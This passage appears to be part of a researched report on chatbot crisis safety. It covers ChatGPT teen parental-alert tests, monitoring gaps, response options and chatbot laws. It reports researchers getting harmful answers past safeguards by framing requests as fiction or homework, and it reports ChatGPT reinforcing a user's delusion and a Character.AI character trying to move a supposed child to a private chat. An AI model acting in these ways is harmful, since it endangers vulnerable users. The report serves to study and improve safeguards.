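The Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested the alerts for its report *Safety Not Found* (2026). Brinsa describes the method in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. Researchers created four ChatGPT accounts for 13-year-olds, in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Ireland. They linked each to a parent's account and waited at least a day. From October 13 to 16, they asked each account the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs, in a new conversation each time.

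The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide. The American and Canadian parents received no alert, though researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. The Irish parent later got a second alert that OpenAI would temporarily pause the teenager's account. None of the alerts concerned eating disorders or drugs.

The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. They then spent up to 20 minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often presenting the request as fiction or homework, and got harmful answers to 49 of those, bringing the total to 98 of 120, or 82%. The researchers chose hard questions and tried to get around the safeguards, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often ordinary teenagers get harmful answers. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that researchers don't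 apply the method consistently across AI products.

Some harmful answers came with warnings or crisis resources, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). In one case, ChatGPT wrote that it couldn't create extremely low-calorie menus, then gave hypothetical examples. A monitor that checked only for a warning or a hotline number would have allowed that answer.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's results on alerts were worse. Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the overall count. The institute's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts without triggering an alert. They got alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute suspects alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

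OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, so it has no obvious financial reason to be harsh.

The British and Irish results count against the institute's theory, because those accounts had almost no history. They fit OpenAI's explanation better, since the researchers had waited a day. But the researchers had also waited with the American and Canadian accounts, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover the missed crisis referrals, since referrals appear in the teenager's own chat. From only four accounts, nobody outside the company can tell whether the classifier, the reviewers or message delivery failed.

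In November 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety (Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, 2026). Alerts that arrive only some of the time can mislead parents, who may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. OpenAI could send a test alert to parents with linked accounts and publish the share of serious cases in which a warning reached someone.

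### What a refusal does to someone in distress

There is little direct evidence on how an abrupt refusal affects a person in a crisis. Experiments on ordinary conversations found that people dislike refusals, but the participants were rating prepared answers rather than asking for help.

Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used AI chatbots for their mental health. Many described the chatbot as a safe place to talk, and some had felt rejected when a safety message interrupted them. People who volunteer for such interviews may like chatbots more than most users do, and the study couldn't measure whether the interruptions made anyone's condition worse.

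A provider that ended every conversation with a person in distress might cut off help that some users credit with keeping them alive. A comment on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a peer-reviewed study in which 3% of users reported, without being asked, that a chatbot had prevented them from attempting suicide. The researchers collected the data in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had no comparison group.

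Long conversations also carry risks. Studies by OpenAI and MIT linked heavy chatbot use with more loneliness and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants. This may be partly because lonely people use chatbots more. The most isolated people would lose most if a conversation suddenly stopped, but they are perhaps also the most likely to be drawn away from human company by a chatbot.

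Hotline messages are useful to someone who doesn't know where to turn, but the fiftieth copy of the same message probably adds little. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, more than 100 suggestions to seek help did not prevent Raine's death. One case can't establish whether such messages work in general, but it is a strong reason not to measure success by the number of referrals.

A provider could compare two kinds of message without withholding help from anyone. It could randomly show users in similar situations either a standard hotline message or one that responds to what they wrote and offers to connect them to a counsellor, then measure how many people in each group contacted a hotline or counsellor and how many abandoned the conversation. Clinicians should design the trial and be able to stop it early.

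### Choosing a response

Providers have five main options, which they can combine:

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with care | Sadness, grief or a passing dark thought | A long conversation deepens dependence |
| Redirect to safer content and human help | Suicidal thoughts or a growing delusion | The change of tone feels like rejection |
| Pause | The conversation itself is making the user worse | The user is alone during the pause |
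| Alert a person | Signs of immediate danger | The warning comes late or reaches the wrong person |
| End the chat | The chatbot is doing harm and other help is in place | The user feels abandoned or goes to a less careful chatbot |

Unlike with weapons instructions, even a correct detection can lead to a harmful response, so the provider has to compare several responses. If p is the chance that the user is in danger, the expected value of a response is

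p × benefit if the user is in danger − (1 − p) × cost if the user is not

Suppose that redirecting the conversation does 10 units of good if the user is in danger and 0.1 units of harm if not, while alerting a parent does 50 units of good if the user is in danger and 10 units of harm if not. When the probability of danger (p) is 10%, redirecting scores about 0.9 and alerting scores −4. When p is 50%, redirecting scores about 5 and alerting scores 20. The two scores are equal when p is about 20%. Abruptly ending the chat may do harm even when the user is in danger, in which case it isn't justified at any value of p.

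The numbers are invented, but they support an approach that starts gently and becomes firmer as the evidence grows. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) recommends a similar approach for the early stages. It recommends that chatbots tone down their content when they detect signs of risk, stop mirroring delusions, connect the user to human support, and frequently remind the user that they are talking to a machine.

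The Raine family wants a stricter rule that would require OpenAI to end conversations automatically when a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The best argument for this is that safeguards weaken over a long conversation, so a model that is supposed to continue with care may fail to do so when it matters most. But the rule would also cut off people who admit to having a plan, and they may learn not to admit it again.

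A better rule would have the monitor use hold-back to block dangerous details about methods every time, while a different model or a human counsellor keeps talking to the user. This resembles Anthropic's rule that Claude should not end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk.

Brooks probably needed a pause. He wasn't asking for forbidden information that a monitor could remove, and by Adler's count most of ChatGPT's messages reinforced his belief. Filtering one message would have let the same chatbot continue, while a new model without the earlier conversation might have judged his theory more soberly. Brinsa describes an extreme case on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. After the app's filter removed a message during a sexual exchange with a researcher posing as a 12-year-old, the character tried to move the supposed child to a private chat. When the chatbot itself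 is the danger, the provider should end the conversation and offer the user another way to get help.

### What the law requires during a conversation

US states introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and enacted 16, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report*. Two earlier laws, in California and New York, cover companion chatbots, which can maintain something like a personal relationship with a user. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, proposed rules for human-like AI services in December 2025.

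| | California, SB 243 | New York | China, December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force since November 5, 2025 | Published for comment until January 25, 2026 |
| If the user expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer the user to crisis services | Detect this and refer the user to crisis services | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
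| Regular reminders | For known minors, at least every three hours: take a break, and this is not a human | For everyone, at the start and at least every three hours: this is not a human | After two hours of continuous use: take a break |

California also requires companies to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. Regulators often revise such rules after consultation, so companies in China should check the final text rather than rely on the draft.

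Neither American law requires a company to stop a conversation or alert a person. China's draft goes much further, and to comply, a company would need enough trained staff to take over conversations at any hour. If one user in 800 expressed suicidal intent each week, a service with 10 million weekly users would have 12,500 such users. Spending 30 minutes with each would take 6,250 hours a week, or about 156 full-time staff. The draft's duty to contact a guardian could also endanger users whose parents are abusive.

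Reminders every three hours are easy to enforce, but their timing doesn't depend on how the user is doing. The Raine family alleges that by March 2025 Adam was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, so California's rule would have produced about one reminder on a typical day. Starting in July 2027, companies must also report to California how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. By that measure, a chatbot that referred the same teenager to a hotline 100 times would look more careful than one that got him help after one referral.
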